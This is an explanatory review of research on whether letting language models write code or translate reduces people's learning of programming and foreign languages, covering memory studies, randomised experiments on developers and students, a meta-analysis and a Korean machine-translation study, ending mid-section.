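# Learning a language or programming yourself, or letting a language model do it: effects on skill and when delegating is reasonable

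## How can someone do better work with a model and still learn less?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to generate text in response to requests. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write computer programs and translate between languages. Many of them are also trying to learn to program or to learn a language. Someone may produce better work with a model but learn less than if they had done the work alone, so psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun to run experiments on how this help affects learning.

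Suppose a student in a first programming course has to write a function (a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result) that finds the longest word in a sentence. The student pastes the assignment into a chatbot and hands in the eight lines of working code it produces. Someone else, six months into learning Spanish, has to write to a landlord in Seville about a broken boiler. They write the message in English, ask a chatbot to translate it and send the translation.

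Using a model raises three separate questions: whether the output is good, whether the person learned anything, and whether they lost a skill they already had. The output is very probably good, since the function runs and the landlord understands the message about the boiler. But it doesn't show whether the student puzzled over all eight lines or copied them without looking. A beginner has little skill to lose, but losing it is a real concern for a programmer with ten years' experience, or for someone who spoke good Spanish at twenty and now uses a phone to translate every message. People often answer one of these questions with evidence about another, as when a teacher sees better homework and concludes that the class is learning faster.

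Researchers distinguish *assisted performance*, which is how well a person does a task while the model is available, from performance on an *unassisted test*, which the person takes without the model. The unassisted test is the usual measure of what someone has learned. They also distinguish *skill formation*, which means acquiring a new ability, from *skill loss*, the decline of an existing ability, which many writers call deskilling. An experiment on beginners provides evidence about skill formation but almost none about skill loss, which takes time and can only happen to people who already had the skill.

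How people use the model also matters. In *delegating use*, the model produces the answer, code or text in place of the person's own attempt, as with the function and the letter. In *tutoring use*, the person does the work and asks for explanations, hints or feedback. For example, the student writes a function that crashes and asks why, or the Spanish learner drafts the letter and asks which verbs are wrong. Some papers call delegating "automation" or "substitute mode", and tutoring "augmentation" or "complement mode". These terms describe uses rather than kinds of user, since the same person can do both within ten minutes.

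Delegating is a strong form of *cognitive offloading*, the use of an outside aid to reduce mental effort. Shopping lists and calculators are milder forms. Offloading is often sensible, and few people regret no longer knowing phone numbers by heart. It becomes a problem when the skipped effort would have built a skill the person wants.

### How researchers measure the difference

If a survey finds that the students who use chatbots most get the worst marks in programming, the chatbots may have harmed them, but it is just as possible that students who were already struggling turned to chatbots for help. The bias could also run the other way. If keen students are the first to try new tools, a harmful tool could look helpful. Researchers can adjust only for the differences that the survey measured.

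In a randomised comparison, chance decides who gets the model, so the groups start out alike on average in ability, motivation and even things nobody measured. If a later gap is too large to be luck, the model must have caused it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials partly because most earlier evidence on deskilling by AI was correlational or came from small samples. But randomised trials tend to be short. The sessions that Liu and colleagues ran lasted about a quarter of an hour, which is very different from using a model daily for five years.

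Studies use different tests, so researchers often convert their results into a common unit, the *standard deviation (SD) effect*. It is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of the scores. With invented numbers: a control group, which worked without the model, averages 50 points on an unassisted test, and the scores have a standard deviation of 20, meaning that a typical student lands within about 20 points of the average. The group that practised with a model averages 46. The effect is

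(46 − 50) / 20 = −0.2 SD.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the model group does better than about 42 in every 100 control students, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Liu and colleagues measured a gap of this modest size in one of their experiments on fractions. Papers report such gaps as *Cohen's d* or as *Hedges' g*, which includes a small correction for small samples.

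An effect measured in SD also depends on how widely scores vary. In a class whose scores have a standard deviation of only 10, the same four-point gap is −0.4 SD, twice as large, though nobody has learned any less. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995), in *Cognitive Tutors*, a review of ten years of tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, called such numbers "virtually meaningless except to establish the direction of the difference". They preferred to set a level of mastery and compare how long each group took to reach it. Most researchers would be less harsh, and few studies of language models measure time to mastery, so comparisons have to rely on SD effects. But a −0.2 from one study and a −0.4 from another may reflect much the same harm.

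### Why producing an answer teaches more than reading one

To write the longest-word function unaided, the student has to remember that a loop can visit the words one at a time, work out that the program needs to store the longest word so far, and recall how to get the length of a word. They will probably make a mistake, see the wrong word come out and have to find out why. A student who reads the finished code does none of this. They only see that each line looks reasonable, which is much easier than thinking of it themselves.

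Psychologists have studied the pieces of this process separately, mostly with simpler material than programs. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) named the benefit of coming up with an answer oneself. In their first experiment, 24 psychology students went through 100 cards. Some saw a pair of words such as *rapid–fast* and read it aloud. The others saw *rapid* and the letter *f*, knew that the rule was "synonym", and had to say *fast* themselves. The rule and the first letter almost determined the answer, so both groups said the same words and differed only in whether they had come up with them themselves. On a recognition test straight afterwards, the students who had produced the words recognized more of them and felt surer of their choices. The advantage appeared in all five of their experiments.

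In Slamecka and Graf's third experiment, producing a word from a cue (*cave* from *save*, for example) helped students remember the word they had produced but did not help them recognize the cue. An experiment on word pairs cannot establish that this carries over to programming. If it does, a person who types a request to a model and reads the reply gets practice mainly in typing requests.

*Retrieval practice* means learning something by recalling it from memory. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 undergraduates read short passages about the sun and about sea otters. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down whatever they could remember of the other, with no feedback. Five minutes later, students recalled 81% of the ideas from the passage they had reread and 75% from the one they had practiced recalling. After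 two days, they recalled more from the passage they had practiced recalling, 68% against 54%, and after a week the figures were 56% and 42%.

A second experiment, with 180 students, used a stronger contrast. One group read a passage about 14 times over four study periods. Another read it three or four times in one study period, then took three recall tests. A week later, the tested group remembered 61% and the rereaders 40%. This comparison slightly favors testing, because each test lasted ten minutes and each study period five, so the tested students spent longer on the task. The first experiment is fairer because both groups spent equal time, and it still found a large benefit from testing (0.83 SD after a week).

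The reversal between the five-minute and two-day tests matters for research on language models, because many experiments test people in the same session in which they used the model. If reading a model's answer works like rereading, an immediate test comes when reading looks best, and will understate how much learners have lost by the following week.

Mistakes can also help people learn. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) reports that trying to answer a question makes later study of the material more effective, even when the learner is bound to get it wrong. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change in what a person knows or can do, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. The two can move in opposite directions. The paper reviews decades of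 research on learning words and physical skills, and concludes that the conditions that produce the most errors during practice often produce the most learning.

Robert Bjork uses the term *desirable difficulties* for conditions that slow people down in practice but help them later, such as testing oneself, spreading study over several days and mixing different kinds of problem in one session. Bjork and Bjork cite an experiment in which students learned formulas for the volumes of solids. A week later, those who had practised the formulas mixed together solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for those who had practised them one type at a time. Bjork and Bjork stress that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the background to get past it. Slamecka and Graf's students could nearly always think of the missing word, with a typical error rate of 6%, but a beginner may stare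 at an empty screen for an hour without getting anywhere.

Learners are bad at noticing this. In Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment, the students who had read the passage repeatedly were the most confident that they would remember it in a week (4.8 out of 7, against 4.0 for the students who had taken three tests), but they remembered the least. In another experiment that Bjork and Bjork describe, people learned to recognise painters' styles better when the painters were mixed together, but most of them said afterwards that seeing one painter at a time had worked better. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) reviewed this literature and found that people often misunderstand how they learn, and so misjudge and mismanage their studying.

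Bjork and Bjork explain why people mistake current performance for learning by distinguishing two quantities. *Retrieval strength* is how easily something currently comes to mind, and *storage strength* is how firmly it is connected to everything else a person knows. Current performance depends only on retrieval strength, while storage strength slows forgetting and speeds up relearning. Reading a clear answer raises retrieval strength fast, so the material feels learned. A student who has just read eight clear lines of code will feel that they could have written them. That feeling is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people report whether they learn more with a chatbot.

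One guess from the same theory is that someone who practised for years, and so should have high storage strength, may be rusty after a long period of delegating but still recover much faster than a beginner could learn. This fits older work on *overlearning*, which means continuing to practise after reaching mastery. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1929 study in which people who kept studying word lists they already knew remembered more of them up to four weeks later. But results for word lists over four weeks are weak evidence about a programming career.

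### How an answer from a model could help

Equally respectable research has found that people can learn more when they are shown the answer, so the case against delegating is weaker than it has looked so far. Beginners who study *worked examples*, which are problems set out with every step of their solutions, often do better on later tests than beginners who try to solve the same problems alone.

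The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. In *The worked example effect, the generation effect, and element interactivity*, Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015) tried to work out when each effect should appear by counting the things a learner has to think about together. For someone new to algebra, solving x + 5 = 8 involves about nine: the symbols, plus the facts that subtracting 5 removes the 5 and that one must do it to both sides. For someone who knows algebra, the whole equation is one familiar object. A beginner searching for a solution uses up the attention needed to learn the method.

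Their two geometry experiments matched this account's predictions. For less knowledgeable students, worked examples were more effective with complicated material, and generating the answer was more effective with simple material. For more expert students, generating the answer was more effective with both.

Chen and colleagues give foreign vocabulary as an example of simple material, since a learner can learn each word separately. So the Spanish learner who asks for the word for "boiler" before trying to remember it probably learns less. In a whole sentence, tense, agreement and word order all have to be right together, so a beginner may well learn more from seeing a good sentence than from producing a bad one. By the same reasoning, a worked example suits the first function in a first programming course, but not the tenth of the same kind.

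Whether a chatbot's reply works as a worked example depends on what the learner does with it. Trafton and Reiser (1993), in *The contributions of studying examples and solving problems to skill acquisition*, found that people learned most from an example when they went on to apply it to a new problem, and learned less when a gap between the two made them forget the example. A student who hands in the eight lines without applying them to another problem misses that practice.

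Quick feedback is another possible benefit, since a beginner can spend an evening looking for a missing bracket and learn nothing from it. In the 1980s Anderson and colleagues built a tutor for LISP, a programming language, that checked a student's code symbol by symbol, responded at the first mistake and supplied the next step if the student was stuck. In a short course, students with the tutor finished the exercises 30% faster and scored 43% better on a later test than students who did the same exercises without it. In a second evaluation, students with the tutor were 64% faster and scored 30% higher. Anderson and colleagues thought the scores were better because some students without the tutor never got all their programs to work, and that these students might have caught up with enough time.

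Later tests found less benefit from the feedback itself. *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring* (Corbett and Anderson, 2001) compared three styles of feedback in a successor to this tutor against having no step-by-step help. Students who got immediate correction finished fastest, but the three tutored groups did equally well on the tests. An earlier trial with the LISP tutor, *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, had found no difference between such conditions in speed or scores. Quick feedback may therefore save time, but there is less reason to think it deepens understanding. These students were also writing the programs themselves. Anderson and colleagues held that skills of this kind are "only acquired by doing", so their results support using a model as a tutor but not delegating the work to it.

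Delegating also saves time that can go to practice. A learner who gets the boiler letter done in two minutes could spend the next half hour talking to someone in Spanish. Laboratory studies of memory mostly don't capture this, because they fix how long people study. If delegating one dull task makes room for three useful ones, a learner could learn more overall, even if they learn nothing from the task they delegated. This depends entirely on what people do with the time they save, which psychology experiments from 1978 did not measure.

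Both sets of mechanisms are plausible, and they probably operate together, in proportions that vary with the learner and the task. Reasoning from them therefore can't show whether the overall effect on skill is positive or negative, or how large it is. Field results so far are mixed. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes school pupils who did worse on a mathematics exam after practising with an unrestricted chatbot, while customer-support workers kept some of their gains when their AI assistant went down. Tsipursky suggests that the support workers learned because they could revise a suggested reply and see how the customer reacted, but calls this a hypothesis because neither study tested it.

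### The models in the experiments and the models now

By December 2026 the strongest models work as *coding agents*, which edit a person's files and write, run and repair whole programs, while a chatbot only replies with text. General-purpose models also translate fluently between the major languages. Most of the experiments on learners used older and weaker systems: the mathematics trial used GPT-4, from 2023, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-5, from 2025. A better model raises assisted performance and leaves a learner fewer mistakes to catch, which removes a bit of accidental practice. It may also explain things better to anyone who asks. The older results may therefore understate both the harm of delegating and the value of tutoring, though they don't show by how much. The model's age matters less for elementary exercises. Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the solution to every problem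 in advance, so a newer model could hardly have given better answers on fractions.

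## Do people learn less programming when a model writes the code?

Even professional programmers can learn less when a model writes correct code for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 people, most of them freelance or professional software developers, who had to learn Trio. Trio is a Python library (ready-made code that programmers build on) for *asynchronous* programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as data from a website. All the participants wrote Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio.

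Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two programs: a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had written instructions with examples and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution to either task on request. Shen and Tamkin asked everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid each person a flat $150. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, what a piece of code does and what is wrong with it. The quiz did not ask anyone to write code.

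The developers with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, and those without it about 67%. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, which means about 77% of the developers without the assistant scored higher than the average developer with it. Those with the assistant finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They saved little time partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing requests. Everyone with the assistant completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

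The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on the code-reading ones. After watching the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin suggest a likely reason, which is that developers without the assistant ran into more errors and learned from fixing them. The median was three errors without the assistant and one with it. A typical Trio mistake is to call a function that has to wait for something without writing the keyword "await" in front of it. Python then prints a warning, and to get rid of it the developer has to find out what "await" is for, which the quiz also tested. This explanation fits the older research on desirable difficulties, but Shen and Tamkin did not plan the comparison between types of question in advance, and they did not control how many errors anyone met.

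With 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. By chance, six people in the control group but only three in the assistant group got full marks on a five-question check of asynchronous programming before the experiment. That could account for some of the gap, though probably not most of it, and a pilot with 20 other people had found an even larger gap. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result doesn't favor the company's commercial interests.

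### Six ways of using the same assistant

The average hides a huge spread within the assistant group. From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of its members into six patterns of use:

| Pattern | What the developers did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then left all the code to the assistant | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
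| Iterative debugging | Kept asking the assistant to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation, then comprehension | Got the code from the assistant, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

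The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the control group, which had no assistant. So the gap between the assistant and control groups seems to come entirely from the lower-scoring half of the assistant group. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it, so typing does not explain the higher scores.

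Developers were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not, but those who had it chose how to use it, so the table can't prove that anyone can keep learning by asking conceptual questions. Eighteen people in the group had already used another asynchronous library. Someone who knew asynchronous programming from such a library would need fewer ready-made solutions and would do well on the quiz anyway. Someone who was lost would keep asking the assistant to fix things, take longest and score worst, as the four people in the iterative debugging row did. The 86% also comes from only two people. Experiments that vary the style of help at random, mostly in other subjects, are a better test.

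### Understanding a program that an agent wrote

Besides skills they can take to their next project, such as using Trio, programmers need to know the program they are working on, and coding agents seem to do the most harm to that knowledge. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board in which players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. A randomly chosen group had a coding agent and could accept or reject each of its changes. The others had a chatbot based on the same model, GPT-4.1, that could not see their code and gave only syntax help and generic snippets of a few lines, so they had to put the program together themselves.

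In a study by Balepur and colleagues, students who used an agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements than students who used a chatbot. Beginners did as well as stronger students with the agent, while stronger students did better with the chatbot. Then, without warning, each student had to answer twelve questions that another model had written about their program. They couldn't look at their code, except for snippets in some of the questions. Overall, the agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot users.

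The result depends on the type of question. When students had to pick which of two snippets that did the same job was in their program, chatbot users got 96% right and agent users 59%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. When asked what a piece of their code was for, they scored 86% and 63%. But when they had to predict how changing a line would affect the game, the two groups scored almost the same, 75% and 74%. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. Recognising one's own snippet is partly a memory test, which favours people who typed the code, much as Slamecka and Graf's students better remembered words they had come up with themselves. The gap in knowing what code was for is more worrying, since a programmer who does not know that will struggle to repair it.

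The seven students who at some point accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, still below the chatbot group's average. The six who at some point just sent the next request, which accepted the previous changes automatically, averaged 62%. Reviewing the changes may not explain all of this difference, because the seven also knew more about web programming to begin with.

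Balepur and colleagues distinguish understanding one's own code from learning a general skill. An experienced web developer who has an agent build an online shop may not know which function updates the basket, but they have lost no skill and could find out with an hour of reading. A student can know every line of a program they wrote and still have learned nothing by writing it, if they used only things they already knew. So the study provides little direct evidence about whether agents stop people from becoming better programmers. It does show an immediate problem that affects experts too. When the program breaks or a colleague asks how it works, the person who had it built may have to start by reading the code.

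To test whether this comprehension gap affected later work, Balepur and colleagues gave all the students 20 minutes to extend their game with another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone had only the limited chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. Their explanation is that the agent users started from better code but understood it less, and the two effects cancelled out. Both effects are detectable in their statistical model, but this finding is less certain than the comprehension gap itself because the experimenters did not control students' scores on the first task or on the questions. An employer might see the result as favouring delegation, since the students who delegated had a better game after the first task and did no worse on the second.

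The agent users realised they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent. One student who used the chatbot asked what the point was of learning it all "when the AI can build it out for you".

### Experiments that found little or no loss

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 69 children aged 10 to 17, who had never written text-based code, were taught Python. Over seven training sessions, they worked through 45 small programming tasks. Half of them could describe the code they wanted and have Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, write it. Codex could solve 41 of the 45 tasks from the task descriptions alone, so these children could have delegated nearly all the work.

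The children with Codex completed more of the tasks and scored 1.8 times as high. On tests without Codex, they did about as well as the others immediately after the training and slightly better a week later, though the later difference was too small to rule out chance. Their learning probably held up because they had to modify every program by hand, without Codex, after writing or generating it. A child who had not understood the generated code would have found out within minutes. The experiment therefore tested delegation followed by practice, which is much better for learning than pasting in an answer and moving on.

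Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, taught Python to university students in Germany, nearly all of them new to the language. The students took a test, spent 45 minutes on short lessons that each ended with an exercise, and then took a matching test of 20 questions, earning a euro for each correct answer. Half of them had ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) during the lessons but not during the tests. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 107 and then 69 students in the analysis. In the first experiment, students with ChatGPT improved by 5.4 questions and the others by 4.8. In the second, they improved by 5.0 and 4.2. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

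The two experiments differed because the laboratory's computers accidentally blocked copying and pasting in the first, so students had to type out their questions and retype any code they wanted to use. In the second, three weeks later, students could copy and paste, and the share of messages asking for a solution rose from 42% to 64%. Students with ChatGPT now solved 18 exercises on average, compared with 14 for those without it. But among students who had solved the same number of exercises, those who could paste got about 1.4 fewer test questions right than those who had to type. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that delegating lets students cover more topics but understand each one less, and that these two effects cancelled out in the 45 minutes students had.

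This neat account calls for some caution, because an exercise that ChatGPT solved counts as covered even if the student never read it. Students who paste will therefore almost inevitably seem to understand less per exercise. The experiments show more firmly that the small inconvenience of having to retype things greatly reduced how often students asked for the answer. When pasting was possible, 42% of the requests for a solution came from students who had not yet attempted the problem.

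Lehmann and colleagues also studied 113 graduate students taking Python courses at a Dutch university in 2023, and there they did find harm. They had no record of who used ChatGPT, so they estimated it from how closely each student's homework resembled ChatGPT's answers, and used ChatGPT's outages as a natural experiment. They calculated that each answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered a student's grade on every later question by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten such answers would then lower a grade by 0.6 in a course where the average was 0.95, which is hard to believe. The later questions were also homework that students could do with ChatGPT, so the grades don't show what students could do unassisted. Using ChatGPT may well have lowered grades, but probably not by this much.

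The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) summarizes the largest of these experiments, by Patrick Bassner and colleagues. Students in an introductory course had 90 minutes for an exercise in concurrent programming, where several parts of a program run at once. One group had ChatGPT, another had Iris, a tutor that gives hints but withholds full solutions, and a third had only the usual web resources. Iris' *Study Results*, a page by the tutor's developers, lists average scores on the exercise of 72% with ChatGPT, 58% with Iris and 30% without AI. All three groups then improved on a knowledge test, with no significant differences between them in how much they improved or how well they understood code.

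The groups therefore differed by over 40 points in assisted performance, but showed no detectable difference in learning. The analysis covers only the 275 of 452 students who passed the quality filters. If the filters removed different sorts of people from different groups, the groups were no longer comparable, even though they ended up at similar sizes (88, 91 and 96). The university warns in its summary that unrestricted AI leads to "less learning", but the tests didn't show that. Students who could get complete answers from ChatGPT learned about as much as those who got hints from Iris. The hints did improve motivation, which was higher with Iris than without AI.

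### Pooling the studies

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies, with 1,069 participants in total, that compared exam results after learning to program with and without AI. The average effect, which gives more weight to the more precise studies, was 0.14 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from −0.18 to 0.47. Since that range includes zero, the studies don't show that AI helped or harmed learning on average.

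The average effect of 0.14 combines two kinds of studies, so it doesn't measure the effect on learning alone. In seven studies, students took the exam without AI, and the effect was −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. In the other three, students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, so the exam measured assisted performance, and the effect was 0.76. No other feature that Maier and colleagues checked, including course length and whether the students were at school or university, explained why the studies differed.

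The interval around the −0.06 estimate includes both a loss of 0.2 SD and a similar gain, so it doesn't prove that AI is harmless. Results also vary a lot between studies. Maier and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a loss as large as Shen and Tamkin's would be unusual but plausible.

Six of the ten studies were also not properly randomised, which can make their results misleading. For example, *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) analysed an online web development course in which various OpenAI models, most recently GPT-5.5, commented on students' wrong answers. Students who received this feedback were less likely to solve related exercises in the final project. However, they already differed from the other students on parts of the project they had started before receiving any feedback. Since the system mostly commented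 on mistakes, students who made more mistakes received more feedback. Mihaylova and colleagues rightly do not claim that the feedback caused the difference.

Maier and colleagues separately analyzed 14 studies of productivity, measured by things like the time a task takes or the number of changes a programmer submits. AI raised productivity by 0.33 SD on average, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The gain was 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two don't differ reliably from zero. Unlike the short, self-contained tasks used in laboratories, real projects involve old code and other people. Studies judged less prone to bias also tended to find smaller gains. The search ended in December 2025 and found mainly studies of tools such as GitHub Copilot, which began by completing lines as the programmer typed, so these figures probably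 understate what current agents can do.

Together, the two averages suggest that people got somewhat more done with AI and learned about as much. But they come from different people, because most of the productivity studies did not test learning, and the learning studies were mostly of students in courses. Shen and Tamkin's experiment measured both productivity and learning in the same people, and the developers who used AI learned less and did not reliably save time.

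### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement may be noise. To detect a loss of 0.2 SD four times out of five, an experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group, and none of the experiments on programming comes close. Bassner's experiment, with about 90 people per group, would often miss an effect below about 0.4 SD. An earlier experiment by the same team had 33 students in three groups and could have detected only a very large effect. *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities* (Chen, 2025) had 24 students and found that full solutions from ChatGPT raised their task scores without consistently raising their knowledge. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to exaggerate it. Shen and Tamkin's pilot found a gap of 1.7 SD, which shrank in the main study, as they had expected. But noise can't explain all of the disagreement, because Lehmann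 and colleagues' two experiments leaned towards a gain and together make a loss of 0.74 SD very unlikely in their setting.

The timing of the tests doesn't explain the pattern either. Roediger and Karpicke's results suggest that delegating should do less harm on an immediate test than on one a week later. But Shen and Tamkin found a big loss on an immediate test, while Kazemitabaar and colleagues found none in children tested after a week. A week is still short, and only records that run for years, such as those of competitive programmers, can show whether small losses add up.

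How much time people spend, and what they do with it, probably matters more. Lehmann and colleagues fixed the study time, so a student who saved five minutes on one exercise spent them on the next. Shen and Tamkin's developers had two tasks, and those who delegated them stopped sooner. Balepur and colleagues' agent users also submitted earlier, so they spent less time with their code before answering questions about it. An experiment outside programming supports this explanation. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and wrote an essay on it within 35 minutes. Those who could use AI worked as long as the others but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. On tests without AI, they scored 0.28 SD higher immediately afterwards and 0.21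 SD higher a week later. However, the task was writing an essay rather than a program, and most of the students used AI to explain things rather than to write for them.

The effect may also differ between beginners and professionals, but the evidence is mixed. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, students who already knew some Python gained more from ChatGPT than those who knew least, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues saw something similar among children who had done well on an earlier programming test. These results suggest that beginners are most at risk, but Shen and Tamkin found a loss at every level of experience, including among developers with more than seven years of it. The findings could be reconciled if years of programming matter less than knowledge of the thing being learned, since all of Shen and Tamkin's developers were beginners at Trio.

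The studies also differ in what they compare AI with. Contractor and Reyes point out that an experiment comparing AI with a good alternative measures its effect relative to that alternative, not relative to ordinary study. Balepur and colleagues had no group without AI because they worried that students in it would cheat. That happened in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, where a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The comprehension gap that Balepur and colleagues found is therefore between an agent and a deliberately limited chatbot, and students working alone might have understood their code better or worse than the chatbot users did. But the choice of comparison can't explain Bassner's result, since he and his colleagues compared ChatGPT with both a restricted tutor and no AI, and found no difference in learning in either case.

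Another possible explanation is that participants had different incentives to learn. Lehmann and colleagues paid students for every correct answer on the final test, so copying a solution without reading it could cost them money. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked participants to work quickly, and Balepur and colleagues did not tell participants to expect questions. The two experiments that gave people the least reason to pay attention found the largest losses. This explanation is only a guess, because none of the experiments varied the incentive. It would also fit ordinary work, where people are rewarded for finishing code by a deadline and are not tested on what they learned.

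## Do people learn less of a language when a model translates for them?

A language learner can hand over several kinds of work, each of which would have trained a different ability. Someone who has a model translate a Spanish news article into English skips recognising the words, working out who did what to whom, and guessing unfamiliar words from context. The person who had the boiler letter translated skipped recalling Spanish words and putting the verbs into the right tense. A phone that interprets a conversation aloud takes over both listening and speaking, which a learner would otherwise have to do within a second or two, with no chance to go back and correct anything. A learner who looks up a single word skips only the attempt to remember it and still has to build the sentence.

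Reading, writing and speaking skills partly overlap, but many people can read a language they can barely speak, so a finding about essays may not hold for conversation. Most of the research is about writing, and much of it was done with Korean and Chinese students of English.

### How researchers measure a learner's writing

Besides giving an overall mark, researchers usually measure four features of a learner's text. *Complexity* is how elaborate the sentences are, and its simplest measure is the average number of words per sentence. *Accuracy* is the number of errors, adjusted for the length of the text. *Vocabulary range* is the number of different words, often with a second measure that adjusts for length, because longer texts contain more different words. *Fluency* in writing usually means the number of words the learner produced, rather than smoothness, as it does in speech.

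Any one of these measures can be misleading on its own. A beginner can get a perfect accuracy score by writing "She is kind. I like her." A learner who attempts "What I admire most is that she stays calm when people shout at her" will make more mistakes but is probably further along.

A pupil who copies machine translation word for word can hand in longer, more varied and more correct English. Many studies look only at writing done with such help. *Assessing the effectiveness of machine translation in the Chinese EFL writing context* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2023) concludes that translation software can help learners improve their writing proficiency, especially their choice of words. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) compares English essays that students wrote with help from older and newer language models. But better essays written with help only show how well students write with the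 tool. To find out what they learned, researchers have to ask them to write again without it.

### What learners keep when the translator is gone

Lee and Kang (2024) studied 59 Korean 14-year-olds in *Effects of machine translation on L2 writing proficiency* ("L2" means second language). The pupils had learned English at school for five years but were still beginners. They first spent 20 minutes writing about a person they respected, without help, and could use Korean when they didn't know the English. About 45% wrote mostly in Korean. Next, they wrote the essay in Korean, put it through Google Translate and used the result to revise their English version. Their teacher corrected the revised essays, and the pupils had a week to study them. They then wrote the essay again without translation, and once more two or four weeks later, with their Korean text to remind them what they had wanted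 to say.

| | First essay, no help | With translation | A week later, no translation | Final essay, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (0 to 5) | 1.6 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Words written | 43 | 124 | 103 | 73 |
| Different words | 18 | 73 | 60 | 47 |
| Words per sentence | 4.9 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| Errors, adjusted for length | 8.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

The pupils' essays improved on every measure with translation and got worse again without it, but were still better than at the start. Lee and Kang conclude that the pupils remembered about half of what they had learned. They did keep 52% of the gain in the number of different words, but only 37% of the gain in length and 28% of the gain in overall score. The comparison also slightly favours the translated essays, because pupils had 45 minutes for those and 20 for each of the others.

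Lee and Kang also conclude that grammar faded more than vocabulary. One girl, who had begun with "My repect person is YJS", could still write "The person I respect the most is YJS" a week after using the translator. In her final essay, she could no longer form a clause beginning with "when" and wrote it in Korean instead. They reason that a learner can take in a new word by itself because it stands out next to its Korean equivalent, but to understand a new kind of clause, the learner has to see how several words fit together, which Google Translate doesn't explain.

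It is plausible that grammar faded faster than vocabulary, but the numbers support this only weakly. By the final essay, the pupils had kept about two-thirds of their improvement in both grammar and vocabulary errors. The clearest sign that grammar faded faster is that pupils who wrote the final essay after four weeks made twice as many grammar errors as those who wrote it after two, but about the same number of vocabulary errors. However, these were two separate groups of about 30 pupils, so the four-week group may simply have been worse at grammar.

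The final essay may have partly tested memory. The pupils had spent a week studying a corrected essay on the same topic, and Lee and Kang think that many of them copied the translation and memorised it. A pupil who has memorised a paragraph about a pop star may be no better at writing about a holiday. Fredholm had found that translation made the vocabulary of Swedish pupils learning Spanish more varied only while they could use it. Lee and Kang suggest that their pupils may have kept more because they wrote about the same thing every time.

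### Why a gain may come from practice alone

All 59 of Lee and Kang's pupils used Google Translate, so without a comparison group we can't tell whether it helped or harmed their learning. Their scores rose from 1.6 to 2.5, but they also wrote the essay four times and had a week to study the teacher's corrections. A second class could have done the same with a dictionary instead of the translator. If its scores had also risen from 1.6 to 2.5, the translator would have added nothing. If they had risen to 3.2, the translator would have held the first class back, even though that class improved.

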